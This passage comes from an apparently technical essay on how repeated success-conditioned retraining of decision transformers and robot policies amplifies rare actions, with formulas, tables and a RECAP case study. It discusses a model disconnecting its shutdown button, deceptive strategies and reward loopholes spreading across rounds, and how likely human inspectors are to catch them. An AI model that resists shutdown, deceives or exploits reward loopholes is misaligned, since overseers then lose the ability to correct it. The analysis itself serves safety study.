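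Retraining does not fix every mistaken choice. If a user keeps asking for 10 points in the earlier gambling example, every episode that reaches the target still contains a gamble, so the model keeps gambling. The convergence theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that success is the outcome the developer wants to maximise.

### Keeping some of the original data

A developer can slow these changes by keeping some human episodes in every round. In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Marks suggests drawing a fixed share of the training data, such as 50%, from the original human recordings.

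Let $w$ be that share, $\beta$ the rare action's rate in the original data, $x$ its current rate in the model's episodes and $L$ its likelihood ratio. The action's rate in the mixed data is $m = w\beta + (1-w)x$. Conditioning on success multiplies the odds by $L$, so the next rate $x'$ satisfies

$$\frac{x'}{1-x'} = L \times \frac{m}{1-m}$$

While the action is rare, this is close to $x' = L\,(w\beta + (1-w)x)$. The part of the rate that comes from the model's own episodes changes by a factor of $L(1-w)$ each round. If this factor is below 1, the rate settles near

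$$\frac{Lw}{1 - L(1-w)} \times \beta$$

The action therefore stays rare only if its likelihood ratio is below $1/(1-w)$. When half the data comes from humans, the threshold is 2. The table shows the long-run probability of an action that starts at 0.1%.

| Likelihood ratio | 90% original data | 50% original data | 10% original data | No original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/0.99 | 0.101% | 0.102% | 0.111% | 100% |
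| 2 | 0.22% | 4.4% | 89% | 100% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 89% | 99% | 100% |
| 100 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% | 100% |

In the ordinary shutdown game, even a small share of original human data works well. With 2%, the rate of disconnecting the button settles at about twice its original level. But even 50% human data does little to stop an action with a ratio of 10. Its rate after successive rounds is about 1%, 5%, 21%, 55% and 79%.

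These figures hold only if human and model episodes reach the target equally often, apart from the effect of the rare action. If the model plays better in general, conditioning selects more of its episodes. For example, if half the data is human but the model reaches the target ten times as often, only one in eleven successful episodes is human, and the threshold falls from 2 to 1.1. A developer who wants the threshold to stay at 2 must keep human episodes at half of the successful data, not half of all the data. That becomes impossible once the target exceeds any return a human demonstrator has achieved.

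### Would people notice a new behaviour in time?

Marks argues that new behaviours may spread slowly enough for people to intervene. If a model finds a deceptive strategy that earns a high reward, the strategy is still rare in its training data, so the model should use it only occasionally at first. People could then give those episodes low rewards before the behaviour becomes common in the data. He acknowledges that after enough retraining without intervention, deception or breaking vases might become both common in the data and associated with high reward.

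In the comments, Marks gives an example in which a model has 10,000 episodes in memory and the user asks for a return in the top 5%. By chance, one episode exploits a loophole and gets a far higher return than any other. The top 5% contains 500 episodes, and 499 of them are ordinary. A model that used the loophole every time would predict those 499 badly, so he expects the model to use it only slightly more often.

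His argument is sound for the first round, but the loophole can spread quickly in later rounds. An exact predictor would use it in 0.2% of episodes. If the model then generates 10,000 new episodes, about 20 use the loophole and all of them land in the top 500, so the rate rises to 4%. The next two rounds raise it to 80% and then 100%. If half of the 10,000 episodes still come from humans, the rates are 0.2%, 2%, 20% and 100%. The human data barely delay the spread because the loophole's initial ratio of about 20 is far above the threshold of 2.

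People might still notice the loophole. If they inspected 100 random episodes per round, they would have an 18% chance of seeing it when the model uses it in 0.2% of episodes, and a 98% chance when the model uses it in 4%. This assumes they would recognise the loophole, which is less likely for deception than for an obvious trick in a video game.

A commenter objected that the change could happen almost at once, because a large network learns how its environment works and might change strategy after one example of a loophole. A very high reward would also change the model's estimate of which returns are possible and which count as the top 5%. The commenter added that someone could tell a model with language skills about a loophole it had never found.

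Marks replied that the commenter had misunderstood the method. An online decision transformer learns to imitate the actions taken in past episodes that earned a given return, not to maximise its chance of earning that return. A program calculates the target return from the stored episodes, so the network doesn't have to estimate where the top 5% begins.

For an exact predictor with a percentile target, Marks is right. The commenter's worry is more serious for real networks, which may generalise from one striking episode, and for other kinds of target. For example, if the user requests the loophole's exact return, the only matching episode contains the loophole, and even an exact predictor uses it every time. Zheng and colleagues set their target during retraining at twice an expert's return. On Hopper, they also tried percentile targets, which Marks prefers for safety, and these performed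 worse.

Another commenter pointed out that the environment must supply the outcomes. If the model generated whole episodes, including the rewards, and then trained on them without selecting among them, the updates would cancel on average. Real rewards add new information about which actions work.

### Refreshing the data after every step

A round of retraining can be a single small update to the network. Russo proves that if the developer collects new episodes after every update, success conditioning becomes REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method that directly raises expected reward.

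Let $\rho$ be the model's success rate and $R$ the reward, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. REINFORCE adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta\,\rho = \mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] = \rho \times \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \;\Big|\; \text{success}\Big]$$

Failed episodes contribute nothing because their reward is zero. The last expectation is the direction that makes the actions in successful episodes more probable, and imitation learning on successes follows the same direction. The two methods differ only by the factor $\rho$, which the developer can include in the step size.

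If the developer takes many gradient steps on the same episodes, only the first is a REINFORCE step. The rest move the model towards the old policy conditioned on success, so the cap from earlier sections applies until the next batch of data. The more often the developer collects new episodes, the more the method behaves like ordinary reward maximisation rather than cautious imitation.

Rarity can still slow REINFORCE considerably. Suppose a policy has one adjustable score for each of two actions and uses softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. A rare action appears in few episodes, so its score changes little at each step. With small steps of fixed size, an action that starts at one in a million needs about a thousand times as many steps to reach 50% as one that starts at one in 1,000. With full rounds of conditioning, it needs only twice as many rounds.

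Researchers have also added reward-maximising updates to decision transformers. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) combines these updates with imitation, while *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (2026) uses them alone. The second method had to drop the relabelling that Zheng and colleagues found essential, because its updates compare an action's probability under the new and old policies, and changing the return label after the episode invalidates that comparison.

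We can also infer little from exact conditioning about how stable a trained network will be. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, 2025) gives explicit estimates of how convergence and stability depend on the environment's transition probabilities, the chances of each next situation after an action.

### Robots that learn from repeated attempts

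Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, uses repeated conditioning to train robots for household and factory tasks. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The model's training method, RECAP, conditions on whether an action was better than expected instead of on the whole episode's return.

In each round, robots attempt a task, and people label each attempt a success or failure and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. The developer trains a critic to predict how many steps remain until success, and uses it to estimate each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the critic predicted. Actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold for the task get a positive label, and the rest get a negative one. The developer then trains the model on all the actions with their labels,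 and runs it with the label set to positive.

On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. Amin and colleagues report that even one round of RECAP often brought a large improvement. Repeated conditioning can therefore work on real machines, but the results don't include how often the robots took any particular rare action.

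Corrections can introduce actions that the robot never tried, which conditioning alone can't do because it can't raise a probability from zero. The program always labels corrections positive, on the assumption that the expert chose well, so it would also reinforce an expert's mistake.

RECAP keeps all the earlier demonstrations and attempts, which slows the spread of a rare action even though the original data become a smaller share each round. Suppose each round adds as many episodes as the original dataset contained, and a rare action has a likelihood ratio of 2. Starting from 0.1%, its conditioned rate would be about 1.1% after ten rounds of training, compared with 50% if each round replaced the old data. The rate would keep rising by roughly the same small amount each round instead of doubling.

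Amin and colleagues also restart from the original pre-trained model in every round, because they found this helped avoid drift. In principle, multiplying each action's original probability by its lift raised to the power $n$ gives the same probabilities as $n$ rounds of retraining with fixed success rates, and it requires no further data collection. The researchers used a power of 1 by default and warn that high powers can push a robot towards extreme, aggressive movements.

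*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that training in batches also lets developers check each new policy on the robot before the next update. To catch a rare harmful action, they would need to look for the action itself, since the success rate may rise as the action becomes more common.
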